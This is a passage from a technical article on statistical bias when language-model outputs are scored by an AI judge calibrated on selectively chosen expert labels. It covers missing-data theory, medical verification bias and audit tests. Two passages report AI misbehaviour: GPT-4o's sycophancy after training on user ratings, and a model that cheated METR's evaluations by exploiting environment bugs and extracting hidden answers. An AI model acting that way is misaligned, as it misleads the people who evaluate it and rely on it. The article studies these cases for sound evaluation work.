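A routine check against the expert labels would make the judge look more accurate than it is. The judge agrees with the experts on 78% of the labelled answers, compared with 72% of all answers, because it is right about 80% of the short answers and only 64% of the long ones, and short answers make up a larger share of the labelled set.

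Adding length to the map brings the estimate back to 56%. Within each of the four groups (short passes, long passes, short fails and long fails), every answer has the same probability of being labelled, so each group's estimated rate is correct. In missing-data terms, the labels are missing at random given score and length, but not given score alone. Because about 40 labels represent 4,000 long passes and 10 represent the long fails, the 95% interval is about ± 6.8 points, wider than the ± 6.2 that 200 random labels gave with a score-only map.

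Under rule C, labelling depends on the outcome: bad answers have a 10% chance of a label and good ones a 2% chance, whatever their score or length. The labelled slice has 440 bad answers and 112 good ones. Of the passes in this slice, 93 of 278 are good, and of the fails, 19 of 274 are. The map therefore assigns 33.5% to a pass and 6.9% to a fail, which gives an estimate of 24%.

Length hardly helps this time, raising the estimate only to 28%. Within every group, bad answers are still five times as likely to get a label as good ones, which divides the odds of a good answer by five in the labeled slice. Among short passes, the true odds of nine to one become nine to five, so the map assigns 64% instead of 90%. Other recorded features would leave the same problem unless they predicted quality perfectly, which would make the labels unnecessary.

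The estimates that each method gives, when the truth is 56%, are:

| Method | Rule A (score) | Rule B (length) | Rule C (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers alone | 39% | 59% | 20% |
| Raw score plus average residual | 77% | 71% | 35% |
| Map using the score | 56% | 66% | 24% |
| Map using score and length | 56% | 56% | 28% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 142% | 80% | 56% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction works under rule C, where the maps fail, but not under rule A, where the maps work. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is a rate among good answers, and its specificity, which is a rate among bad ones. Rule C changes how many good and bad answers get labels but picks at random within each class, so the estimates of both rates are right. Under rule A, the slice contains too many fails, so sensitivity appears to be 49% instead of 83%, and the formula returns an impossible share.

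The success under rule C requires labelling to depend only on the outcome. If users complained about long bad answers more often than short bad ones, the specificity estimate would also be wrong.

### Why more labels do not help

If the team labelled ten times as many answers under rule B, it would label 90% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones, for a total of 5,000 labels. The estimate would still be 65.9%, but its 95% interval would narrow from about ± 3.5 points to ± 1.2. Neither interval contains the correct value of 56%, so the extra labels would make the team more confident in a wrong estimate.

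Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a general version of this result. Take a population of N items, of which a fraction f ends up in the data for whatever reason. The difference between the recorded average and the true average is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between the outcome and being in the data. This is the covariance formula again, with the covariance written as a correlation times two standard deviations. It is pure algebra and holds for any dataset, provided the recorded values are themselves correct.

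Under random sampling, the typical size of ρ is about 1/√N, so it shrinks as the population grows. Under self-selection, it may not shrink. If ρ stays fixed as the population grows, the ratio of the error to a random sample's standard error grows with √N. Meng calls this the law of large populations.

Even a tiny correlation can cause a large error. Using a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump, meaning that his voters were very slightly less likely to appear in the data as Trump voters. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, has the same mean squared error as one from a random sample of about 400. In an evenly split election, an analyst who treated those 2.3 million answers as a random sample would get an estimate about 76 standard errors from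 the truth.

In the running example, the score-only map from 500 rule B labels is about as accurate as 25 random labels without a judge. The map from the 552 rule C labels, even with length included, is only about as accurate as three random labels.

The error in a recorded average vanishes as f approaches 1, but evaluators use judges because they cannot afford to label nearly every item. They also cannot calculate ρ from the labelled items alone, because it depends on outcomes they did not observe.

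### Precedents in medicine and economics

Medical researchers studied this problem decades before anyone used a language model as a judge. A cheap diagnostic test corresponds to the judge, and a costly or invasive procedure corresponds to the oracle. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers have little information about cancer in men below it. Begg and Greenes analysed this kind of bias, called *verification bias*, in 1983 and proposed a correction.

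The medical literature also distinguishes between rules A and B. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, if the test result alone decides who gets the reference procedure, the test's predictive values remain unbiased. If doctors also consider other information about the patient, they are affected. A predictive value is the chance of disease given a positive result, or of no disease given a negative one, which is the kind of quantity a calibration map estimates.

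Sensitivity and specificity are less robust. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when only patients with a positive test get the reference procedure, sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low. It also warns about studies in which different patients get different reference tests. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, 131 patients had normal or near-normal scans. Of these, 57 had an angiogram, the reference procedure, and researchers used a different standard for the other 74. An AI evaluation would have the same weakness if it used unit tests to grade some programs and a reviewer to grade others.

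Researchers often failed to notice the bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites several surveys of the literature. Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later survey found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Among 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, 31 had it.

Economists were more concerned with something like rule C. James Heckman's 1979 paper *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* dealt with cases such as wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. People are more likely to take a job if it pays well, so the wages of workers may overstate what otherwise similar people without jobs could earn. Heckman showed that a regression on the selected sample leaves out a term, the average unmeasured influence on the outcome among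 those selected. Economists could therefore treat selection bias as a familiar problem, an omitted variable.

Machine learning researchers usually call this problem *selective labels*, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). A bank, for example, learns whether a borrower repays only if it approves the loan. The loan officer may have noticed something that affects repayment but is not in the file, and Lakkaraju and colleagues set out to address such unrecorded factors. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2024) treats the problem in econometric terms, as a form of sample selection in which the decision and the outcome may share unmeasured causes.

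If past decisions depended only on recorded features, labels are missing at random, but Ulichney and Coston stress that nobody can test this assumption directly from the observed data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* adds that standard adjustments for sample selection often fail even without hidden factors, because past decisions may have left certain kinds of cases with no observed outcomes, a violation of positivity.

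This is still a problem in evaluating AI systems that advise human decision-makers. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core of the problem as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the decision process that the system is meant to improve.

### Flagged outputs and disagreements

Evaluators of language models use labelling rules that resemble all three of these. The evidence that these rules cause bias ranges from published figures to reasonable suspicion.

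Reviewing only the outputs that a classifier flagged is an extreme case of rule A, in which all other outputs have zero probability of being labelled. Suppose the experts in the running example see only answers that the judge failed. Every bad answer they find is then one that the judge caught, so the judge appears to catch all bad answers, when it actually catches 58%. The PSA example has the same structure, and medical studies document this inflation well. The same arithmetic makes the bias plausible in AI review queues where reviewers see only flagged outputs.

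Labelling only the items on which judges disagree is a bad way to calibrate a judge, even though it puts the experts' time where the judges are least certain. It is better suited to data cleaning of the kind described in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*.

Suppose the running example had a second judge that makes the same kinds of mistake as the first at the same rates. Once quality and length are fixed, the two judges' mistakes are independent. The judges would disagree on about 3,000 answers. By symmetry, an answer that only the first judge passed is exactly as likely to be good as one that only the second passed, and here that probability is 49.8%.

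A map learned from the disagreements would therefore assign the same value to a pass and a fail, as though the first judge's score carried no information. About 1,100 bad answers, nearly all of them long, would pass both judges and never reach an expert. Real judges differ in accuracy, so the first judge's score would usually still look somewhat informative, but less so than it is.

### Thumbs, complaints and votes

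Rating buttons are an inexpensive way to collect human verdicts on a chatbot's answers, but few users press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times in roughly 36,000 conversation turns (0.6%), and these ratings came from 2% of conversations.

Ratings can be biased when the decision to press the button depends on the quality of the answer, as in rule C. Low coverage alone does not cause this bias, since a lottery could also pick 0.6% of turns. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed thumbs ratings of the chatbot Claude, describes the people who leave them as a self-selected subset and cautions that the rated conversations may differ systematically from typical use. That caution is sensible, but it is not a measurement of the difference. The study used these ratings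 because the company keeps them longer than ordinary conversations, which let it examine changes over time. A trend in such data could reflect a change in the conversations or in who presses the button.

Suppose users are satisfied with about half of all turns, 0.6% of turns get a rating, and satisfaction has a correlation of 0.005 with leaving a rating (a figure borrowed from the election only as an illustration). Meng's formula then gives a bias of about 3 points. With 200 ratings, the 95% margin of error is ±7 points, so nobody would notice the bias. A product with a thousand times the traffic would have 200,000 ratings and a margin of ±0.2 points, but the bias would still be about 3 points.

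*Reading Between the Lines* tested inferring users' satisfaction from their next messages instead. This method covers 83% of turns, far more than the buttons, but it is also selective because it cannot use conversations in which the user wrote only once, about a third of the total. Presumably, some of those users got what they needed at once and others gave up.

Complaints are harder to use than thumbs because they confirm only bad answers. Suppose a team receives 440 justified complaints about its 10,000 answers. There may be 4,400 bad answers with a 10% chance of a complaint, or 880 with a 50% chance, and the team cannot tell which from the complaints alone. The chance also varies from one bad answer to another. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives a medical comparison, in which a sick person's decision to visit a doctor depends on their finances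 and the severity of their symptoms. Similarly, users are more likely to report an obvious, serious error than a subtle one, so a judge calibrated on complaints would learn mainly from obvious failures.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

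OpenAI blames what the ratings reward and does not discuss which users chose to leave them, so its account does not support citing this as a case of label selection. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company likewise blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. Agreeable answers might still have been rated higher if every user had rated every answer.

The episode is better evidence that users' approval in the moment is a poor oracle label for what they need. Selection may have made the problem worse, but this is conjecture. OpenAI's pre-launch checks would not have settled the question either. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

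Votes on model arenas may have a similar bias. Visitors to Chatbot Arena bring their own prompts and decide whether to vote. They may vote more readily when one answer is clearly better or when they know the subject well, and either habit would make the votes unrepresentative of all the conversations on the site. This bias is plausible, but a good result from a calibration method on arena data neither confirms it nor rules it out. Chen and colleagues, for example, drew their labels at random from the recorded votes and checked their estimates against those same votes, so their experiment could not show whether voters resemble other visitors.

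### Dropped runs

Evaluators can also lose outcomes after the system has run, by excluding attempts that crashed, timed out, ended in a refusal or broke the rules. Suppose a policy attempts 100 tasks, solves 60, fails 20 and crashes on 20. Its success rate is 60% if crashes count as failures and 75% if the evaluators drop them. Dropping them is harmless only if the crashes are unrelated to how the policy would otherwise have performed. That may not hold, because hard tasks often take longer and give a system more chances to crash.

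METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published unusually clear figures on the effect of such choices when it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or extracted hidden information about the expected answer.

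| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs multiplies METR's standard estimate by six, so it is not a neutral choice. It also leaves no data for several long tasks, the ones that would show whether the model can do long work. Positivity therefore fails for those tasks, which is why the interval is enormous.

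The result depends on how the rule-breaking attempts are counted, and it is unclear which estimate is closest to the truth because nobody knows how the model would have done on those attempts if it had followed the rules. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, and counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

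## Can the data at hand show that labels were selected?

An evaluation's records show which items have an oracle label, and they normally include every item's judge score and features. Evaluators can therefore test whether the labelled items resemble the others. If the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the labelled items were not chosen at random. Finding no such difference does not rule out harmful selection, because whether selection does harm depends on the outcomes of the unlabelled items, which nobody has seen.

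### The balance test

The simplest test for selection compares the labelled items with the whole pool, one recorded variable at a time. Under rule B, which labels 9% of short answers and 1% of long ones, 90% of the labelled answers are short, compared with 50% of the pool. In a random sample of 500 answers, the share of short ones would typically differ from 50% by about two points, so chance cannot explain a 40-point gap. Under rule C, which labels 10% of bad answers and 2% of good ones, the judge passed 50% of the labelled answers, compared with 65% of the pool. This 15-point gap is about seven times the typical chance error.

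Comparing only lengths would have missed rule C, because 47% of its labelled answers are short, which is within the range of chance. The test should therefore cover every recorded variable. Little's chi-square test, published in 1988, combines these comparisons. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), a high value on this test is evidence against labels being missing completely at random. When only the oracle label is ever missing, the test amounts to comparing the averages of all the recorded variables at once.

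You can also train a classifier to tell labelled items from unlabelled ones, then test it on items it has not seen. A classifier can pick up combinations of features, or patterns in the text itself, such as reviewers avoiding answers that contain code. The usual measure is the probability that it ranks a random labelled item above a random unlabelled one. If a lottery chose the labelled items, this probability is 0.50, apart from chance variation. The table gives the best value that any classifier using score and length could reach in the running example.

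| Labelling rule | Short, among labelled (pool: 50%) | Passed, among labelled (pool: 65%) | Best classifier | Error of the map using score and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (by score) | 63% | 27% | 0.70 | None |
| B (by length) | 90% | 53% | 0.71 | None |
| C (by outcome) | 47% | 50% | 0.60 | 28 points too low |

Rule C, the only one of the three that misleads this map, is also the hardest to detect.

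The balance test can also help a team decide which features the calibration map needs. Suppose the team using rule B repeats the comparison separately for short and long answers and finds that the judge passed 50% of the labelled short answers and 50% of all short answers, while for long answers both figures are 80%. Length therefore explains all the visible selection, and a map that includes length corrects for it.

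With many features, each combination may contain too few items to compare. Lee and colleagues use a 1983 result from Rosenbaum and Rubin, which shows that if labels are missing at random, labelling is independent of the outcome among items with the same labelling probability. Evaluators can therefore group items by labelling probability alone. Lee and colleagues show that this independence holds approximately within narrow bands of probability. Evaluators usually have to estimate the probabilities, and they can check the estimates by repeating the balance test within each band. If labelled and unlabelled items in a band still differ in length, the estimates are wrong.

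### A selective slice that passes

One can easily construct a harmful rule that the balance test cannot detect. Under rule D, a manager asks for labels on 5% of each of the four groups (short passes, short fails, long passes and long fails) but lets the reviewers choose which answers to label. The reviewers skim the answers and are five times as likely to pick a bad one as a good one from the same group.

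Of the 500 labelled answers, 50% are short and the judge passed 65%, exactly as in the pool. Because of the quotas, the labelled set matches the pool on both more closely than most random samples would. The best classifier scores 0.50. Yet only 28% of the labelled answers are good, compared with a true share of 56%.

Trying several correction methods would not expose the problem either. When the labelled slice matches the pool in score and length, the labelled average, the raw score plus the average residual, both calibration maps and the Rogan–Gladen formula all give the same estimate, here 28%, and a team might well take that agreement as confirmation.

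### Why the labelled items cannot verify missing at random

Rule C shows why a better test would not help. The 2,500 short passes contain 2,250 good answers, and rule C labels 45 of these and 25 of the bad ones. We would expect about the same counts if only 1,607 of the short passes were good and every short pass had the same 2.8% chance of a label.

| Short passes | Rule C | Random labelling within the group |
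|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 2,250 (90%) | 1,607 (64%) |
| Chance of a label if good | 2% | 2.8% |
| Chance of a label if bad | 10% | 2.8% |
| Labelled and good | 45 | 45 |
| Labelled and bad | 25 | 25 |
| Unlabelled | 2,430 | 2,430 |

The team sees only the last three rows, which are the same in both worlds. The other three groups have similar counterparts. No calculation on the observed data can therefore provide evidence for one world over the other, even though the true share of good answers among all 10,000 is 56% in one and 28% in the other.

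Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved this in general in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. They take any fitted model in which missingness depends on the unseen values and split it into a part that describes the observed data and a part that predicts the missing values from the observed ones. Only the first part affects the fit, so they can replace the second with the prediction that would hold if the data were missing at random. The new model fits exactly as well as the old one but makes different predictions about the missing values.

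We can reach the same conclusion for a yes-or-no label by counting. Each group of answers has three counts (labelled good, labelled bad and unlabelled), but only two can vary freely because the total is known. A missing-at-random model also has two adjustable numbers per group, the share of good answers and the labelling probability. It can therefore fit any counts perfectly, so the counts can't be used to test it.

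This limit applies when only one variable has gaps. If some answers have a verdict from one expert, some from another and some from both, an assumption about how the labels were selected may be testable. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) examines models of two yes-or-no variables that need seven parameters. The observed proportions have eight free values, so the data can contradict the model. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* finds that one version of missing at random is always testable when two or more variables are incomplete, and that such tests can refute the assumption but never verify it.

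Software will still produce what looks like a test. For example, the models that economists developed from Heckman's work estimate the correlation between unmeasured influences on the outcome and on selection, and an analyst can check whether it differs from zero. *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable* (2016) warns that estimates from these models may be sensitive to the assumed form of the relationships. Molenberghs and colleagues make the same objection to tests of missing at random against a specific alternative, because the result is valid only if the alternative model is right.

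A newer test, from *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026), has a similar limit. It checks a related condition by filling in the missing values from a candidate model and comparing the completed data with the model's own distribution. If the two disagree, the model may be wrong, the condition may not hold, or both. If they agree, the condition may still not hold, because a process that violates it can produce the same observed data as one that satisfies it.

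Knowing how the labels were chosen gives better evidence. If a script drew the sample using only the recorded score and length, and every drawn answer got a verdict, the labels are missing at random by design. If reviewers read the answers before choosing which to label, they saw more than the records contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a reason for caution about human decisions in general. It derives only a range for certain performance measures when the decision-maker may have seen more than the recorded features, and gives single values only under a missing-at-random assumption.

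### Why held-out accuracy is no test

Machine learning teams usually check a model on data they kept out of training, and cross-fitting does much the same within the labelled slice. This check is good at catching overfitting, but it cannot detect label selection because the held-out items went through the same selection as the training items.

Rule B's score-only map would pass this check, even though its estimate for the whole pool is 9.9 points too high. Among typical held-out items, 85.5% of the passes and 29.6% of the fails are good, as the map predicts. The residuals therefore average zero, overall and at each score, and a chart of predicted against actual rates would show no error.

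The average residual in the pool combines those of the labelled and unlabelled items. If p is the fraction labelled,

E[Y − f] = p × E[Y − f | L = 1] + (1 − p) × E[Y − f | L = 0]

Held-out validation estimates only the average residual among labelled items, E[Y − f | L = 1], which is zero here. The unlabelled items are 95% of the pool, and their average residual is −10.4 points. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* raises the same problem for methods that rely on an algorithm's assessment of its own accuracy, because accuracy on the unlabelled cases cannot be assessed under selective labels. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) observes that selectively labelled data do not determine a model's average loss without further assumptions.

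Held-out residuals are still worth breaking down by recorded features. Among rule B's labelled passes, the average residual is +4.5 points for short answers and −25.5 for long ones, which shows that the map needs length as an input. Under rules C and D, the same breakdown shows no problem with a map that already uses score and length.

Researchers who study selective labels avoid the problem by starting with complete data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) took a lending dataset in which every outcome was known, simulated ten loan officers whose decisions hid some of the outcomes, and measured accuracy on fully labelled test data. An evaluation team can run similar simulations to see how well its method works under a suspected labelling rule, but it cannot learn from them which rule its own reviewers followed.

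### Labelling some of the unlabelled items

The most direct way to find out whether labelling depended on the outcome is to label a random sample of the items that reviewers left out. If labels are missing at random given score and length, the new labels should have the same distribution as the old ones within each group, apart from chance.

Under rule D, the map predicts that 28% of the unlabelled answers are good, but the true figure is 57%. Labelling a random sample of 100 of them would show a gap of about 30 points, with a 95% margin of about ±9. This would easily expose the failure, which the original 500 labels did not reveal. A transport test also uses the average residual in such a sample, and it can cover new policies and periods.

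For this comparison, a script should draw the sample, and every drawn answer needs a verdict. If reviewers skip the difficult ones, the new labels are selective too. The new verdicts must also follow the same standard as the old ones. If the follow-up reviewer is stricter, the team could mistake the difference in strictness for selection. To avoid this, the same reviewers should grade a mixture of new and previously labelled answers without knowing which is which.

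Evaluators of stored answers can obtain missing labels more easily than lenders can, because an expert can grade an answer months after the policy wrote it. User ratings are more like loans, because a team cannot find out later what a user thought of an answer at the time. The team can ask an expert instead, but then it is comparing two different oracle labels.

### Comparing reviewers and periods

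When a follow-up sample is impossible, differences in labelling rates between reviewers may help reveal selection. Suppose a script divides the answers at random between two reviewers. A busy one labels 2% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, and a thorough one labels 40% and 50%. Good answers then make up 64% of the short passes the busy reviewer labels and 88% of those the thorough reviewer labels. Both received the same kind of answers, so if labelling were random within the group, the shares would differ only by chance. The thorough reviewer's figure is also closer to the true 90%.

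Statisticians call the choice of reviewer an *instrument*. *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable* defines a valid instrument as one that predicts whether an outcome is observed but doesn't directly influence that outcome. *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022), which applies the idea to genetic studies, states the second condition as independence between the instrument and the outcome, in the whole population, among items with the same recorded features.

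The team can check the first condition by comparing labelling rates. It cannot fully check the second, which involves the missing outcomes, but random assignment makes that condition a reasonable assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* assigned its simulated loan officers at random. Contraction, the method in *The Selective Labels Problem*, also uses differences between human decision-makers. It lets researchers compare those decision-makers with predictive models even when unrecorded factors influenced the decisions.

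The missing-at-random assumption can be tested with a valid instrument. *Missing at Random or Not* (2020) develops a formal test using a discrepancy measure that is much larger when the assumption fits poorly. The test performed satisfactorily in simulations, but its reliability depends on the validity of the instrument. If the two reviewers' shares differ, either labelling depended on the outcome or the reviewers were not comparable.

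Evaluation is harder than lending here because the reviewer who chooses an answer often also grades it, whereas the loan officer who approves a loan does not determine whether the borrower repays. If the thorough reviewer is also more lenient, the shares would differ even without selection. The remedy is to have one person choose the answers and another grade them.

Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that labelling is random. If the thorough reviewer had labelled 10% of the good answers and 50% of the bad ones, both reviewers' shares would be 64%, because each would be five times as likely to label a bad answer. Comparing reviewers can detect selection only if they differ in how strongly they favour labelling bad answers, which a difference in workload does not guarantee.

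Time periods can serve the same purpose. If the labelling rate halved in August because two experts were on holiday, August is a useful comparison as long as the policy, prompt mix and grading standard stayed the same. It is not useful if a new model version went live that month. *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random* (2025) calls this kind of independence from the outcome a critical consideration when choosing an instrument. Random assignment of reviewers is easier to defend than a chance difference between months.

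### Do the labels span the scores?

Positivity is easier to examine than missing at random because, as Ulichney and Coston note, the observed data can partly test it. If none of 1,000 long fails has a label, a team can be fairly confident that the average labelling probability for long fails is below 0.3%. If none of 50 has one, the probability could still be as high as 6%.

For judges with many score levels, Landesberg and Narayan check what share of target answers score below the lowest labelled score or above the highest. An isotonic map has no labels to fit there, so it gives these answers the value it assigns to the nearest labelled score. If the lowest labelled score is 60 and the map assigns it 30%, an answer scoring 10 also gets 30%.

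By default, when more than 5% of the answers are out of range and the map is flat at its ends, they refuse level claims and report only rankings and bounds until new labels cover the gap. The exemption for maps that are not flat is surprising, because if the map is still rising at the highest labelled score, holding it constant beyond that point probably underestimates the answers there. A cautious team would apply the 5% limit whatever the slope.

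The limit holds because outcomes run from 0 to 1. The map cannot be wrong by more than 1 on any answer, so 5% of answers can add at most five points of bias. That is still a lot for the kind of evaluation Landesberg and Narayan had in mind, which aims to detect differences of about two points. The bound is tighter if higher scores never mean worse answers. If the map ends at 80%, for example, the true rate for higher scores must lie between 80% and 100%, so 5% of answers can add at most one point.

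A range check is easy to pass. Two labelled answers, with scores of 5 and 98, would cover nearly the whole scale even if every other labelled answer scored between 60 and 90. Counting the labels in each score band is more informative. With a pass/fail judge, one labelled pass and one labelled fail are enough to cover the range, so rules A to D all have an out-of-range share of zero.

Landesberg and Narayan also measure how far two distributions of scores overlap. For each band of scores, they multiply the two distributions' shares and take the square root, then add up the results. Identical distributions give 1. They require at least 0.85 before reweighting one policy's logged answers to evaluate another. In the running example, the same calculation for the labelled answers and the pool gives 0.92 under rule A, 0.99 under rules B and C, and 1.00 under rule D. Rule A has the lowest overlap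 but is the only one of the four that leaves the score-only map correct.

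## What does a transport test measure, and what does a pass prove?

A calibration map can have labels at every score and still give wrong predictions for a new policy. In a *transport test*, evaluators draw a random *audit sample* from the target population, get an oracle label for every item in it, and compare those labels with the map's predictions. The test can detect an average error from any cause, including selective labelling, a new writing style or a change in the judge. But at the usual audit sizes, a map that is wrong by ten points often passes.

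### The identity behind the test

The residual is the oracle label minus the map's prediction, Y − f(S, X). The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so in any target population T,

E_T[Y] − E_T[f(S, X)] = E_T[Y − f(S, X)]

The left side is the true average minus the map's estimate, which is the error evaluators want to know. The right side is the average residual, which they can estimate from a random sample of labels. Landesberg and Narayan base their transport test on this identity, which holds for any function f, however the team learned it.

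Under rule B, which labels mostly short answers, the score-only map's estimate of 65.9% is too high. The map's average residual is −9.9 points over the pool but zero on its own training labels, so the audit needs new labels.

A failed test does not identify the cause. A change in the policy could also produce a residual of −9.9 points, and so could an audit reviewer who grades more strictly than the original reviewers. Chance error in the map contributes too. Landesberg and Narayan split the average residual into a real change in the relation between score and outcome, and estimation error, which shrinks as the map is trained on more labels.

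### Running the test

The procedure is a one-sample t-test:

1. Draw m items at random from the target population and label all of them.
2. Apply the existing map, without refitting it, and compute each residual.
3. Divide the average residual by its standard error, s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the residuals.
4. Reject transport at the 5% level if the result is above about 2 or below about −2.

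Suppose the team audits 100 answers with rule B's map, and the sample happens to mirror the pool. The average residual is −0.099 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the standard error is 0.045. That makes t −2.2, and the map fails. If the average residual had been −0.08 by chance, t would have been −1.8 and the map would have passed.

This version treats the map as fixed. If the team learned it from 200 random labels, the map's average prediction has a standard error of about 3.2 points. With 200 audit labels, the plain t-test would then reject about 17% of the time even if the relation between score and outcome had not changed. Those rejections can reflect real error in the map, since a map fitted on 200 labels is usually off by a few points, but a properly computed confidence interval for the policy's quality already allows for that error. To test for a change in the relation itself,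 Landesberg and Narayan use the jackknife to include the map's uncertainty in the test.

Testing several policies raises the chance of a false alarm. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. Landesberg and Narayan use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with four policies, each fails only if its p-value is below 0.0125.

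That correction makes good maps less likely to fail, but passing a bad map is usually the worse mistake in an audit. With 50 audit labels, the stricter threshold lowers the chance of catching rule B's map from 34% to 17%. A team that treats a pass as permission to reuse the map therefore makes that permission easier to get when it tests more policies.

### A weaker condition than surrogacy

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they judge a treatment by an early marker, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting to count heart attacks. Prentice (1989) proposed a strict criterion for such surrogate endpoints. In Landesberg and Narayan's version for judges, the oracle label must be independent of the policy once the score and features are known:

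Pr(Y | S, X, policy) = Pr(Y | S, X)

An answer with a given score and length would then be equally likely to be good whichever policy wrote it.

Athey and colleagues (2019) developed the *surrogate index*, which combines short-term measures, called surrogates, into a prediction of a long-term outcome. Researchers learn the index in one dataset and apply it in another. According to Landesberg and Narayan, the second dataset often lacks the long-term outcome, so researchers must assume that the surrogates are sufficient and that the two datasets are comparable. Evaluators of language models can usually buy some oracle labels for the second dataset, so they can test part of what Athey and colleagues had to assume.

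Transport tests check only part of surrogacy because transport is a weaker condition. If Prentice's condition holds and the map is correct for the original policy, the average residual is zero for every policy whose scores and features the map covers. The reverse does not follow, because the average can be zero while the map is too high for some answers and too low for others. A claim about one policy's average needs only transport, but a pass supports that claim only for the mix of answers in the audit.

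### Errors that cancel

A map can fail on a new policy even if it was built without label selection. Suppose the team learns the score-only map from a very large random sample of the pool. The map correctly assigns 71.5% to a pass and 27.1% to a fail. The team uses it to compare two new policies, one that writes only long answers and one that writes only short ones. Each policy's answers have the same pass rate and the same shares of good answers as pool answers of that length.

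| Policy | Judge passes | Map's estimate | Truly good | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers only | 80% | 63% | 52% | −11 points |
| Short answers only | 50% | 49% | 60% | +11 points |
| Original pool | 65% | 56% | 56% | 0 |

The map puts the long-answer policy 13 points ahead when that policy is really 8 points behind. Yet an audit of the original pool would find an average residual of zero, because the pool contains equal numbers of long and short answers and the map's errors on the two cancel.

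*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows why this kind of error is so harmful in comparisons. If a pass/fail judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both policies, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so it shrinks but keeps its sign as long as J is positive. With the running example's J of 0.41, an 8-point lead would appear as about 3 points. If the error rates differ between policies, the measured difference can shift or reverse. Here they differ because the judge prefers long answers, and the score-only map removes only part of that effect.

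Testing each new policy separately would catch both failures. So would testing long and short answers separately in the original pool, which would show average residuals of −11 and +11 points before either policy existed. The team could then add length to the map so that it gives the right answer for both policies.

Landesberg and Narayan also suggest splitting the audit into ten score bands. This would not have helped here, because the map is right on average at each score in the pool. Score bands can detect errors that cancel out in the overall average. Suppose a policy has the usual pass rate of 65%, but 66% of its passed answers and 37% of its failed ones are good. The true average is still 56%, so the map passes the overall test, even though it is about 6 points too high on passes and 10 points too low on fails. If a later version of the policy passes more often, the errors will no longer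 cancel.

Subgroup tests are difficult because each group needs its own labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 11-point errors, the team would need labels for about 155 long answers and 108 short ones. Splitting 200 audit labels into ten score bands leaves 20 in each, with a 95% margin of error of about ±20 points. A team with a small audit should therefore choose two or three subgroups in advance, based on what it knows about the judge's biases.

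Another approach is *multicalibration*, which adjusts a judge so that its confidence is accurate within many overlapping groups, such as long answers or answers from the judge's own model family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses this method to reduce calibration errors within groups on benchmarks of pairwise preferences. The guarantee covers only groups whose errors the method's representation of the answers can capture, so the judge's confidence could still be inaccurate for an unusual new style.

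Landesberg and Narayan say that evaluators can postpone the audit when they only want a ranking. That is reasonable for a first look at similar policies, but risky when the policies differ in style, because the bias then differs between them and can reverse the ranking.

### The published tests

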